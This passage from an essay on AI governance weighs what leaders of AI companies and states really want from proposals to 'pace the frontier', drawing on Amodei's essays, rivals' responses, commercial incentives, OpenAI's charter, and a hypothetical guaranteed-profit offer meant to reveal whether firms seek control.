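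The responses to Amodei's essay in September went further. Sam Altman, who heads Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI as well. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Alberto reports that Hassabis also supported the proposal.

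They mostly asked one another for tests, inspections and time for safety research, which are remedies for carelessness. Nobody asked a competitor to change what it would eventually use AI for, as a Warden would. This is good evidence that the American companies are mostly not fighting over what the universe should look like.

A company's willingness to slow down alongside its rivals is weak evidence of how much it would mind losing to them, because it rules out only the most extreme hostility. In the race models, even a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster would rather have both sides be careful than have both cut corners, provided its own chance of winning stays the same. If a company accepted a slowdown that let a rival overtake it, that would be stronger evidence. Amodei's proposal doesn't go that far with China, since he wants any slowdown to preserve the American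 lead, and backs limits on selling advanced chips to China partly for that reason. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noticed that an earlier Anthropic proposal to slow or pause training also came with strict limitations.

Pacing is also compatible with very different goals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when anybody in a given country, or in the world, develops AI above a stated level of capability. Musk and Faggella could both want that for at least a few years and still disagree completely about what to build.

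By November Amodei was describing a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei (2026) gives three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason would disappear if everybody paused.

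The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Dario Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if everyone took part. Amodei's earlier remarks suggest that he would accept a temporary one. The September essay listed four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. But he expects AI to cure most major diseases, so he would lose a great deal if the pause never ended. He and the supporters of a permanent ban therefore want different futures, even if they agree about what to do this year.

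### Why the reasons people give are weak evidence

Amodei says he wants to slow down because the technology is dangerous, which may be true, but his company was also ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. An agreement to slow down tends to suit whoever is in front. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes a similar point about Musk, whose company had raised $20 billion to build faster. Trump called the fears a hoax, but also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer, which the economist George Stigler gave long ago, is that industries usually get the regulation they want.

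Commercial motives don't prove that the stated ones are false, since a person can be both frightened and ambitious. Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", which Quartz read partly as a way of positioning his company. The statement is easy to make and helps with regulators, recruits and investors, so he would have reason to make it whether or not he meant it.

The incentives affect the four reasons differently. Fear of a careless rival and national security are respectable reasons almost everywhere. It is harder to tell investors that one wants more money than a competitor for its own sake, or to tell a foreign government that one wants to change how it rules. A founder who hoped to fill the galaxies with a particular kind of mind would probably keep quiet, because the idea would alarm nearly everybody else. Few companies talk about such goals, which is only slight evidence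 that few of their leaders have them, but it is not evidence that their leaders do have them.

What people give up is better evidence of their goals than what they say. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks the company has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes not, and that in other cases it may have had little choice. He also thinks the promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees has not been fully kept, partly because companies don't want to reveal trade secrets.

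Amodei asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, so that those companies take an interest in the practices too. He also wants competitors to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Both requests fit a fear of careless rivals better than a simple wish to win. But on China, the New Indian Express counted three paragraphs about chips in his September essay and one sentence about sharing information on incidents with Beijing. If he were worried only about Chinese accidents, he would probably have said more about helping China avoid them, so the proportions suggest a concern with security, such as the threat of Chinese drones, or with something beyond it.

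### An offer that would tell them apart

One could learn more about what each actor wants by offering it what it says it wants. Suppose four companies expect the first to build superintelligence to get 70% of the industry's profits, and the other three to get 10% each. A company with a 40% chance of winning can expect 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 10, or 34%. If someone guaranteed it 40%, whoever won, in exchange for giving up any say over how the winning system behaves, a company that only wanted money should accept. If it refuses, it may value that say at more than 6% of all the industry's future profits.

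But a company might also refuse because it is overconfident. If it puts its chance of winning at 60%, it expects 46%, so turning down 40% makes business sense. Or it might not trust the guarantee, or fear that the winner would be careless. A second offer could address that fear by adding strict inspections of whoever is ahead. If the company were sure of the money and the safety and still refused, its leaders would have to want control for some other reason. They might care how AI treats people everywhere, or they might enjoy being in charge, which is a personal preference that a share of the profits can't satisfy either.

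Real refusals are harder to interpret. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and its board replied that OpenAI was not for sale. The board turned down a great deal of money and kept control, but investors were then discussing much higher valuations for the company, and the board had good reason to distrust a competitor who was suing it.

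OpenAI's 2018 charter came closer to a proper test. The company promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. If it feared only careless rivals, "safety-conscious" would have been enough. Adding "value-aligned" lets it keep competing with a perfectly careful project whose aims it dislikes. So far no leading company has stood aside for another on such grounds. When Altman endorsed pacing, he offered evaluators but did not offer to give up OpenAI's place in the race.

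For states, the equivalent would be verified limits that left both sides equally strong and equally careful. A government that wanted only security should accept them, and one that still insisted on being ahead would show that it wanted something more. Nobody can offer such limits yet, because nobody can verify them. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which a government that wanted only security would probably do too.
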